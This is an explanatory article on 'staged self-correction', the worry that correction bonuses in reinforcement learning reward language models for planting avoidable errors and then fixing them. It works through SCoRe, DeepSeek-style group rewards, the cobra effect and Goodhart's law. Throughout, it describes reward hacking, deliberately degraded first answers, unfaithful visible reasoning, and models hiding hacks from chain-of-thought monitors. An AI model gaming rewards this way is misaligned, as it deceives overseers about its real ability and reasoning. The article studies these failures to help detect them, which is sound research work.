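# Staged self-correction: do models that make errors in order to fix them learn to act for their overseers?

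## What is staged self-correction?

In staged self-correction, a language model writes an error it could have avoided and then repairs it, because training has rewarded that sequence. Reinforcement learning might produce this pattern. The concern arises from methods that teach models to catch their own mistakes. These methods need mistakes for the model to correct, and rewarding it for repairing a mistake can, under some conditions, also reward it for making one.

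A simple arithmetic problem shows why the pattern is hard to see. Suppose we ask a language model, in three separate runs, for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7.

| Run | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Clean solution | 4 × 6 × 8 = 192. Now 7 × 27 = 189, and 192 − 189 = 3. The remainder is 3. |
| Real slip, found and fixed | 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 1. Wait, 7 × 27 = 189, and 192 − 189 = 3. The remainder is 3. |
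| Planted slip, "fixed" | 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 1. Wait, 7 × 27 = 189, and 192 − 189 = 3. The remainder is 3. |

The two runs with a slip match word for word. In the real slip, the model got the remainder wrong and found the error when it checked. In the planted slip, the model could have written 3 straight away, but it wrote 1 because earlier training had rewarded answers that go wrong and then recover. The runs differ in why the model wrote 1, which depends on its training and internal state and may not show in the text.

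The slip comes from a real model's trace in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The model first computes 192 modulo 7 as 1. After a stock prompt saying that its solution might contain an error, it tries again and gets 3. From this trace alone, a reader cannot tell whether the model made the mistake deliberately.

### How a reward changes what a model writes

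A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. The *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a rule that turns an input into a distribution over outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's internal weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The score is called the *reward*, and it can come from people, from a model trained on people's preferences, or from fixed rules and tools such as compilers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, groups rules and tools under automated feedback.

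The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is simple enough to follow in full. The company trained a model called R1-Zero on questions whose answers a program can check. For each question the policy wrote 16 outputs. The program rewarded each output for a correct final answer and for keeping to a required format. The algorithm then compared each output with the others in its group:

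A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and A_i is its "advantage". If we ignore the format reward, and 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, while a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy.

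The advantage applies to the whole output, so if one of the four right outputs contains the slip and repair from the table, the update makes both more likely. The rule for which earlier outputs a later reward reinforces is called *credit assignment*, and this version of it is coarse. By itself, it doesn't favor slips, because a clean solution gets the same reward.

The balance can shift when trainers add a *correction bonus*, extra reward for a wrong attempt followed by a right one. Kumar and colleagues added one because models under ordinary training kept learning to give their best answer on the first attempt and then change little or nothing on the second. In the later phase of their method, the reward for the second attempt includes the term α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two attempts and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If scores are 0 or 1, the term is positive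 only when the first attempt is wrong and the second is right, and negative when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### Grading the answer and grading the steps

*Visible reasoning*, which researchers usually call chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer and which people or other models can read. R1-Zero had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as working memory on hard problems, because in the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. On an easy problem, such as finding a remainder, the model may not need to write anything down, so the written steps are a weaker guide to what it computed.

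Trainers can grade this text or ignore it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines outcome supervision as feedback that comes only after the final output. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, which is expensive because a human expert or a formal verifier has to check every one. With outcome supervision alone, the learner has a full record of the steps but no label for whether any of them was correct, according to *The Critical Horizon* (2026). A model can write out its reasoning under either kind of supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares methods that all have the model write out its steps, but only some of them grade those steps.

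Checking final answers is known to pass solutions that "reach the correct final answer using incorrect reasoning" (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a reward compresses many different behaviours into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

An answer checker gives all three runs in the table the same reward. A step checker can penalize the error by marking "leaves a remainder of 1" as wrong, but it marks that line wrong in both runs where it occurs. Process supervision can discourage slips in general, which may remove the incentive to plant them, without distinguishing planted slips from accidental ones.

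### What an overseer can look at

The *overseer* is the person, grading model or program that judges the model's work. An overseer can use a *monitor*, a model or program that reads visible reasoning and flags misbehaviour. A monitor depends on readable text, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes readability from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model actually reasoned. The planted slip is readable but unfaithful. It is an example of *performative reasoning*, which is visible reasoning that does not reflect the state of the computation behind the answer. Another example is deliberation that continues after the answer is settled. A monitor that sees only the text of the remainder problem has the same information as a reader of the table.

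Researchers can also look for evidence of staging in a model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes between the input and the output. They train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on those activations to identify what the model represents, such as its current answer. If a probe indicated "3" while the model was writing "1", that would be some reason to think the error was staged.

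Both tools are useful against *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and traces the problem to a flaw in the reward function. Wang and colleagues write the gap between the developers' intended objective, r\*, and the reward they can compute, r̃, as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where x is the input and y the output. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*. If a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, training may instead produce *obfuscated reward hacking*, in which the model keeps hacking but its visible reasoning no longer reveals it.

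Developers want a self-correcting model to be right as often as possible and to fix the errors that remain. A correction bonus rewards the fixes, so a policy can earn more by making more errors and then fixing them. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), which trains models with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer, describes the exploit: "degrade the first answer so that there is always something to correct".

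### Genuine, staged and idle

In a *genuine correction*, the model makes an error without knowing it, then finds and fixes it. In *staged self-correction*, the model makes an error it could have avoided (a *manufactured error*) and then fixes it, because training has rewarded that sequence. In *idle reflection*, the model makes no error but re-checks or doubts its answer and leaves it unchanged, as in "The remainder is 3. Wait, let me check that. 7 × 27 = 189, so yes, 3."

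All three can use the same words. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that reconsideration in DeepSeek's models often opens with "wait" or "alternatively". Some studies look for reflection by searching for such words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) searched for "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". A keyword search can find candidate passages but can't tell which of the three each one is. In the best-known example, which DeepSeek published, an intermediate version of R1-Zero breaks off a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and announces an "aha moment". The model then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it had the first time, so the passage doesn't establish that there was an error to find.

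Manufactured errors, which come from the policy itself, also differ from errors that experimenters choose and insert. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserts "The answer is 3" as the model's own reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and tests whether the model corrects it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, put artificial errors into reasoning chains and trained models to recognise and correct them.

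"Staged" describes what the training rewarded and doesn't imply conscious intent or a plan to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable whatever produced them, so a policy can drift towards making and repairing errors without representing that it is doing so. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, makes a similar point about reward hacking in general, that unmeasured qualities can be neglected without any malicious agent.

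In a middle case, a correction bonus gradually makes a model more careless on its first attempt. When it writes "1", it has not worked out the right remainder, so a probe would find no hidden "3". But the model used to get such sums right, and still would without the bonus. This counts as staged self-correction because the error was avoidable and the reward made it more likely. So a probe that finds no hidden answer is not enough to show that a correction is genuine.

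The middle case is easier to detect over many problems than in one trace. *First-attempt accuracy* is how often the model's answer is right before any revision. In an invented example with 100 problems, a model gets 60 right at the first attempt before training with a bonus and repairs 4 of the rest, ending on 64. After training, it gets 40 right at first and repairs 24, again ending on 64. Counting successful repairs would show a sixfold improvement, and checking only final answers would show no change. The fall from 60 to 40 is the sign of a problem, though attributing it to the reward would require a comparison with the same training minus the bonus.

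### Three claims

The worry about staged self-correction contains three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. Training rewards can pay for manufactured errors.
2. Models have learned to produce them.
3. A model that produces them is on the way to acting for its overseers more generally.

The claim about rewards can mostly be checked by calculating, from the reward function and the rule for credit assignment, whether making an error and then fixing it earns more than answering correctly at once. A reward could have this flaw even if no model had ever exploited it. Economists call the general problem the cobra effect, in which a bounty on a pest makes the pest worth breeding.

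Whether models have learned the behaviour depends on what happened in their training runs. Training can only reinforce outputs the policy produces, so a policy that rarely produces the exploit may never learn it. Penalties for moving far from the starting policy may also discourage staged errors in first attempts. A trainer who knows about the flaw can watch for falling first-attempt accuracy and stop the run.

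The claim that models learn to act for their overseers is about generalisation, and it is the most speculative. Wang and colleagues argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that this habit can then spread. Planting slips might be an early case of this. If so, we would expect it to occur alongside *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested or graded. But a model could also learn to plant slips in arithmetic as a narrow habit, without representing a grader or changing anything else it does. Finding models that try to impress their graders in other ways would not settle the question either, because they could have learned to do so without ever planting a slip.

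## What does the cobra effect predict about paying for corrections?

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial Delhi. A British official thought the city had too many cobras and offered a bounty for dead ones, so some residents began farming cobras. When the administration found out, it cancelled the bounty, and the farmers released their now worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told the story this way in 2012 on Freakonomics, an American radio programme about economics. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the name in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*.

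Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, points out that there is little evidence that any of this happened. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched newspapers and government papers of the period for *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. It found the rumour, but no contemporary record of a cobra farm or a prosecution. In September 1873 a British newspaper reported an allegation that people in Madras bred cobras for the reward, but doubted it because the countryside held so many wild snakes that there seemed to be no limit to how many people could catch. In 1877 the Bombay government opposed higher rewards, arguing that they would encourage breeding, but it cited no case. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the same government that breeding was "highly improbable". Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical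 official, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding ever to be profitable.

Officials had foreseen the danger by reasoning from the incentive alone. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes a trial of cobra rewards that one of them, Edward Nicholson, ran in Bangalore in 1873. He first paid 8 annas (half a rupee) per cobra, and villagers brought in as many as 20 at a time. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, the supply fell sharply. He concluded that a low reward would barely reduce the cobra population, while a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places, "kept alive until required for the market".

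The evidence from Hanoi is better. In 1902 the French authorities feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread plague, so they offered about a cent per rat. Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, found a file of daily kill totals in the French colonial archives and spent years piecing together the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials paid for tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats delivered to city hall. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then discovered rat farms in the suburban villages and a trade that brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that people also cut off rats' tails and released the animals to breed.

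The kill totals had looked like progress, rising from a few hundred rats a day in April to 20,114 on 12 June. It is unclear from Vann's accounts how many of these came from bounty hunters and how many from exterminators hired by the city. The forms recorded only how many rats had died in each district, so nobody could have used them to find the farms.

### The cobra effect as a case of Goodhart's law

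Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four types:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes into unusual conditions, where the measure and the goal come apart.
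- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between them.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

They place the cobra effect in the adversarial type and call the Indian story a "supposed" one. What distinguishes it from other adversarial cases is that the regulator supplies the motive. In their notation, an agent that began with goal G_A0 ends up, once the regulator offers an incentive, with

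G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

where M_R is the regulator's metric. In what they call a normal cobra effect, the agent then raises the metric by changing some cause that the regulator had not observed or had treated as constant. In Hanoi, that cause was the number of rats. They also describe a non-causal version, in which the agent selects so hard for the metric that regressional or extremal failures appear, without changing any cause.

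A correction bonus fits the normal version of the cobra effect. The number of repairs a model makes depends on how well it finds errors and how many errors there are. The trainer wants to improve the model's skill and may assume that the number of errors is outside its control, but the model can also make more errors to repair.

| Pest bounty | Training for self-correction |
|---|---|
| Bounty | Correction bonus |
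| Dead cobra or rat's tail handed in | Repair displayed in the text |
| Wild snakes or rats | Natural errors, which the model would make without the bonus |
| Breeding | Manufactured errors |
| Fewer pests in the city | Fewer wrong answers |

The Hanoi rat bounty, which paid for tails, is the closer match for a grader that checks only wording. A rat catcher could hand in a tail while the rat was still alive, and a model can write "wait, that's wrong" without repairing anything. Rewarding such phrases would encourage reflection that fixes nothing. A reward given only when a wrong answer becomes a right one is harder to fake because it requires an actual error, but the easiest way for a model to earn it may be to make an error and then fix it.

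### What the analogy predicts

If the bonus works like a bounty, first-attempt accuracy should fall while the number of successful repairs rises. A developer who tracks only repairs would see only an increase, as the Hanoi authorities did in their kill totals.

The errors should also be easy to fix. A breeder has no reason to raise animals that are hard to catch, and a model gets no bonus for an error it fails to repair. Training should therefore favour slips like a wrong remainder, which one line of arithmetic can fix, over a mistaken approach to the whole problem. To test this, researchers could give the model errors from another source, at the natural mix of difficulty, and compare its repair rate on those with its repair rate on its own. A model that plants easy errors should do much better on its own. A gap alone would not prove planting, since a model may find its own errors easier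 to fix for other reasons, but it would be evidence of planting if the bonus widened the gap.

The third prediction is that a model gains more from planting errors as its natural errors become rarer. Similarly, the newspaper that doubted the breeding rumour in 1873 reasoned that nobody needs to farm snakes where wild ones are plentiful. A model that gets 60 of 100 problems right on its first attempt can already earn the bonus on the other 40 if it can repair them, and planting errors could add at most 60 more bonuses. A model that gets 98 right has only two natural chances to earn the bonus and 98 chances to plant an error. Whether it gains by planting errors depends on what a correct first answer is worth, which the next section works out.

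Nicholson's problem with the size of the reward may also apply to corrections. A small bonus may not stop the model from ignoring its second attempt, the habit Kumar and colleagues introduced their bonus to break. A large one may give the model an incentive to make errors so it can fix them.

In the Delhi story, breeders released their snakes when the bounty ended, although nobody has documented the release. Errors may likewise persist after the bonus for corrections is removed, which is also worth checking. A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model solves the problem cleanly or makes an error and fixes it, so a model that has learned to plant errors has no direct reason to stop.

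### Breeders plan, and policies need not

A cobra breeder foresees the payment and acts to get it, whereas training reinforces what a policy has already written. The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* criticizes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification for relying too heavily on the picture of a regulator facing an agent. That picture fits reinforcement learning poorly, because training is closer to rewriting the policy than to offering it a payment.

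A model rewarded for corrections does not need to be more capable to produce the cobra effect, because it can stumble into it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) allows that agents can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" failures of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) took roughly the opposite view of adversarial failures, which it defined as the policy actively manipulating the measure. It expected none in its experiments because its models were not powerful enough to carry out such strategies.

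A bounty can also increase the supply of a pest when nobody is breeding it. In 2007 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. A researcher had estimated the post's pig population at around 1,000. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than 1,000 pigs, but the population had grown. Freakonomics reported rumours that some people bought tails from pig farms and meat processors. But the end of a drought had also given the pigs more food, and the post had let hunters put out canteen leftovers as bait, which fed the many pigs they did not shoot. The population could grow without anyone wanting more pigs, and a policy that drifts into carelessness under a correction bonus would be a similar case.

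A policy can learn to stage errors without foresight, but only if training assigns credit to the error as well as the repair. If training reinforces only the text of the repair, the model learns to repair. It can also learn to make the error if training reinforces the two together.

The lack of foresight also weakens the third prediction. A breeder can start a farm as soon as he sees that wild snakes are running out, but a policy that is right 98 times in 100 rarely writes an error followed by a repair. Training therefore has few such sequences to reinforce, even if they would earn a high reward. As a model improves, planting errors may become both more rewarding and harder to discover in training.

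Staging an error is easier than breeding snakes. Fayrer thought breeding would never pay because snakes take so long to mature, whereas a model can write a wrong remainder in one line. The main drawbacks for the model are losing any reward for a correct first attempt and the risk that the repair will fail.

### Could a model plant errors for its later self to fix?

*AI Mistake Seeding*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies this worry to conversations. It raises the possibility that a chat model could learn to correct a mistake in its previous message and then make a new one so that it has something to correct in the next.

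An anecdote in the discussion of the post describes a pupil who did this at school. His class had to write a draft, proofread it and hand in corrections. His first draft contained too few errors, so he got a bad grade for the correction step. In later essays he added typos and grammatical errors on purpose and got an A for the whole assignment.

The pupil could plan ahead, and his grade covered all the stages. But a chat model is usually rewarded only for its last response, an objection the post itself raises. Even if the judge prefers a correction to an answer that was right all along, that reward does not reinforce the earlier message containing the mistake. The model would learn to correct mistakes it finds, but not to make them on purpose.

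This objection has force when training treats each message separately, but much less when the error and its correction appear in the same piece of visible reasoning, because a recipe like DeepSeek's gives the whole output a single advantage. Training on whole transcripts would also avoid the objection, though the post describes this as a poor idea if anyone is doing it.

The post's main answer is an "outer loop", any process that selects among strategies over several rounds of training. The clearest example would be training many models and discarding the worst at each stage, but the post acknowledges that AI companies don't train language models this way because it is too expensive. The post also describes a hypothetical model that recognises it is in training and plants easy mistakes so that later versions can earn reward without their preferences having to change. This would require foresight,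 unlike the version the post develops furthest.

Suppose a model generates the conversations that serve as prompts in its next round of training. A judge discards the poor responses, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest. The post imagines four response strategies inside the model. A is helpful. B makes small mistakes and corrects any mistake it sees. C and D are harmful. B loses to A at first, but the mistakes it leaves behind appear in the next round's prompts, where B is good at correcting them.

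The numbers below are invented, though the 75% and 25% in the first row follow the post's illustration. The first round uses prompts from outside the model that contain no mistakes. After that, the model writes all the prompts, and the share containing a mistake equals B's share of the model's responses.

| | A | B | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge keeps, if the prompt has no mistake | 90% | 75% | 25% |
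| Judge keeps, if the prompt has a mistake | 50% | 95% | 25% |
| Share of responses at the start | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share after round one | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Share after round two | 48% | 43% | 9% |

In round one, each strategy writes 100 responses. The judge keeps 90 from A, 75 from B and 50 from C and D together, 215 in all, so B's share is 75/215, or about 35%. In round two, 35% of the prompts therefore contain a mistake, and the judge keeps 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 50% = 76% of A's responses and 0.65 × 75% + 0.35 × 95% = 82% of B's. In a third round under the same rules, B's share would overtake A's, 49% to 48%.

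The result depends heavily on how strongly the judge favors corrections. If the judge kept 90% of A's responses whether or not the prompt contained a mistake, B would still be behind in round two, with 82% of its responses kept. B could pull ahead only if more than three quarters of the prompts contained mistakes, and the share would never get that high. If outside prompts made up half of round two, only about 17% of prompts would contain a mistake, and even the judge in the table would keep more of A's responses than of B's.

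The argument also has a weakness that the post does not address. Strategy B both plants mistakes and corrects them, but a strategy could do one without the other. A strategy E could correct mistakes as well as B does but never make any. The judge would keep 90% of E's responses to clean prompts and 95% of its responses to prompts that contain a mistake, so E would do better than B on clean prompts and at least as well on the rest. B's mistakes would then help E by giving it more chances to make corrections. Planting could still spread if the two habits were linked. For example, a conversation that began with strategy B might tend to continue with it, so that B usually got to correct its own mistakes.

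The post cites meta-learning research in which an outer loop led a model to give up reward now for more later, but it has no data on planted mistakes. It started from an impression that recent models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, were subtly misaligned, and it describes the whole idea as "just a hypothesis".

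## When does a training reward pay for a manufactured error?

Training encourages a model to plant errors only if the reward for the repair outweighs both the lost reward for a right first answer and the risk that the repair will fail. Training must also credit enough of that reward to the text containing the error. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check a given reward.

The best-documented case is SCoRe, a training method that Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2024. They used it to train two Gemini models, 1.5 Flash on mathematics and 1.0 Pro on programming. In SCoRe, the model answers a problem, receives an instruction to correct any error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether anything needs fixing.

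### Why plain training taught models not to revise

Before training, the model correctly answered 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate its own two-attempt transcripts, keeping only those in which a wrong answer became right. Second-attempt accuracy stayed at about 41%. Adding transcripts in which both answers were right stopped most of the changes from right answers to wrong ones, but revision still raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Another version, which paired wrong answers with right ones, raised it by 1.8 points. That model got better at correcting the fixed set of errors it had trained on but worse at correcting the errors it was now making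 itself.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current errors. But when the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts, with no gap opening between them. The model soon learned not to change its answer. On the training problems, writing the best possible answer and then repeating it gets the same reward as improving a poor answer, so the reward did not favour revision.

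SCoRe tries to break this tie in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and strongly penalizes first attempts that drift from the original model's. This trains the model to change its answer between attempts. In the second stage, the first attempt receives a reward of r₁ and the second receives r₂ plus a correction bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the main experiments, α was 10.

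### What a first attempt is worth

How much of the second attempt's reward should count towards the first? Reinforcement learning usually settles this with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 each attempt gets credit only for its own reward, and at γ = 1 the first attempt also gets full credit for whatever the second one earns. The return credited to the first attempt is therefore

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − αγ)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

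The number multiplying r₁ turns negative once αγ exceeds 1. Beyond that point, for any given result on the second attempt, training penalises the model for having been right the first time. With α = 10 and γ = 1, the four possible sequences earn:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Return credited to the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
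| Right | Wrong | −9 |

Suppose the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one. A right first attempt then gets a reward of 2, and a wrong one has an expected reward of 11 times the probability that the model fixes it. Staging an error therefore raises the expected reward if fixes succeed more than 2 times in 11, or about 18% of the time. A model that plants errors in its own arithmetic should easily fix them that often.

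Real models sometimes spoil right answers when they revise them, which makes staging an error even more attractive. If the model keeps a right answer with probability q and repairs a wrong one with probability p, a right first attempt earns 11q − 9 on average and a wrong one earns 11p. The right attempt earns more only if q exceeds p by more than 9/11, about 82 percentage points. After SCoRe training, the mathematics model kept 98% of its right answers and repaired 14.5% of its wrong ones, a gap of 83 points, so a right first attempt would have earned only slightly more than a wrong one. The programming model kept 94% and repaired 32%, so a wrong first attempt would have earned about 3.5 and a right one about 1.4. These repair rates are for natural errors, which are presumably harder to fix than planted ones would be.

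### Why SCoRe itself did not pay for errors

Kumar and colleagues state in an appendix that all their experiments used γ = 0. The return credited to the first attempt is then r₁ alone, so a planted error lowers that return by 1 and brings no offsetting gain.

By the time the model writes its second attempt, r₁ is fixed, so the bonus's −αr₁ term changes the reward by the same amount whatever the model writes next. In this kind of training, a constant shift has no effect on the average update. That leaves a reward of (1 + α)r₂, which gives the second attempt eleven times the weight of the first. This can teach a model to revise well, but it gives no credit to an earlier error. The bonus could still make the first attempt worse, but only as a side effect of an update aimed at the second, since both attempts come from the same weights.

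The researchers also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model again collapsed into not revising. Here αγ is 0.8, so two right attempts earn 1.8 and a repaired error earns 1.6. Since being right the first time still earned more, the result is not evidence that rewarding staged errors more highly fails to produce them. With α = 10 and the same γ, a repaired error would have earned 8.8, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would do then.

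The results fit a method that gives no incentive to plant errors. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems.

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

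On MATH, first-attempt accuracy rose by more than 7 points. The researchers also ran SCoRe without the bonus, which isolates the bonus's effect. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% in both cases, while second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it. The net effect of the second attempt improved by 15.6 points, of which 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones.

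HumanEval shows a more suspicious pattern, with first-attempt accuracy falling while repairs nearly doubled, but the fall is too small to explain the extra repairs. Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two of the 164 problems, while repairs rose from 13 to 25. Even a large fall could have come from some other part of the training, because the comparison is with the original model. A model that had learned to plant easy slips would have improved mainly at fixing its own errors, but the share of another model's faulty programs that the SCoRe model could fix also rose, from 47.3% to 60.6%. That 13-point gain is close to the 15-point gain in its repair rate on its own HumanEval errors, which suggests real skill.

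### One score for a whole chain of thought

SCoRe can withhold credit from the first attempt because the two attempts are separate messages. Reasoning models usually write the error and the repair in one continuous output, which a recipe like DeepSeek's scores as a whole. This assigns credit in the same way as setting γ to 1, so whether staging an error earns a higher score depends on the reward alone.

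In this example, a model produces a group of 16 outputs for one problem. Eight are clean solutions, four contain an error that the model repairs, and four contain an error that it leaves in, which makes the final answer wrong. The table gives the reward for each kind of output under three invented grading schemes, with the resulting advantage in brackets.

| Grading | Clean | Repaired | Unrepaired |
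|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right final answer | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.73) |
| The same, minus 0.5 for any wrong step | 1 (+0.82) | 0.5 (0.00) | −0.5 (−1.63) |
| The same as the first, plus 0.5 for a recovery | 1 (+0.23) | 1.5 (+1.15) | 0 (−1.61) |

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces clean and repaired traces equally, but it also discourages errors in traces where they are not fixed. The average advantage of making an error is −0.58 over the eight traces that contain one. This pressure against errors weakens as the model gets better at repairing them, and it would disappear if every repair succeeded.

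With the penalty for wrong steps, training reinforces only the clean solutions in this group. The model still has an incentive to fix its errors, because fixing one raises the reward from −0.5 to 0.5.

With the recovery bonus, the update reinforces repaired traces five times as strongly as clean ones. A model that could have answered cleanly gains from planting errors if it repairs more than two thirds of them, because its expected reward, 1.5 times the repair rate, then exceeds the reward of 1 for a clean answer. In this group it repairs only half, so errors still lower its average reward. The bonus becomes more harmful as the model improves. If the group instead had twelve clean solutions, four repaired ones and no unrepaired ones, the mean reward would be 1.125. Every clean solution would fall below that mean, so the update would make clean solutions *less* likely. The same happens with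 any mix of clean and repaired solutions, as long as every answer is right.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met a version of this problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for moving towards the goal and did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, getting the reward each time it moved towards the goal.

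Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). A trainer gives each state a "potential", Φ, which measures how promising it is, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. The reward for progress then equals the penalty for the same amount of backsliding, so a round trip adds nothing to the total. They proved that adding this term never changes which policies are optimal.

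The correction bonus is such a reward without the term for the first attempt. Let the potential be α times the correctness of the latest attempt, starting from 0 before the model has written anything, and set γ to 1. The full scheme would give αr₁ for the first attempt and α(r₂ − r₁) for the second, which add up to αr₂. With α = 10, and counting the ordinary reward of 1 for each right attempt, two right attempts would then get 12 in total and a repaired error 11. The correction bonus includes only the second term. If training credits it to both attempts, the model loses no bonus for getting the first answer wrong and gets the full bonus for correcting it, much like the cyclist.

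Adding the missing reward term would remove the incentive to plant errors. But if the task has a definite end, the theorem also requires the potential to return to 0 at the end, which cancels the remaining αr₂. Plain training had failed because revising and never revising were equally good on the training problems. A bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged also leaves that tie in place, though it may still help a model find revision sooner. To make revision strictly better, a trainer has to give up the theorem's guarantee and check the particular reward by hand.

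### Which published rewards have the flaw?

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, name the problem directly. They warn that a reward for the difference between two attempts may lead a model to degrade the first. Their own method, CoCoS, trains models of about one billion parameters to write and then revise short programs. It applies a single reward to both attempts:

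(r₂ − r₁) + w·r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of test cases that each program passes, and w sets how much a good first attempt counts. (The paper's symbol for this weight is γ, but it is not the discount factor used above.) At w = 0 only the improvement counts. Training then often raised the reward by what the paper calls "deliberately decreasing" r₁, though the learning curves show only that r₁ fell. At w = 1 the first attempt drops out of the formula, and the model did not learn to correct itself. At w = 2 training was unstable.

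They settled on w = 0.5, which still has the flaw. A repaired error earns 1 and two right attempts earn 0.5, so staging an error earns more on average whenever more than half of the repairs succeed. Yet one of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 9.0% to 45.0% right at the first attempt on a set of basic Python problems, and reached 54.2% at the second. A model they trained only on its second attempts got 46.4% right at the first, so the reward does not seem to have lowered first-attempt accuracy much.

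The repair rate probably explains why. The trained model kept 96% of its right programs and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. If we count each program as either right or wrong, a right first attempt was worth about 0.46 and a wrong one about 0.20. To gain from an error, the model would have had to find a kind it could fix nearly half the time. Small models would struggle to find one because they revise so little. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had changed almost nothing in 93% of the cases where its second program was wrong, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A stronger model might behave differently under the same reward.

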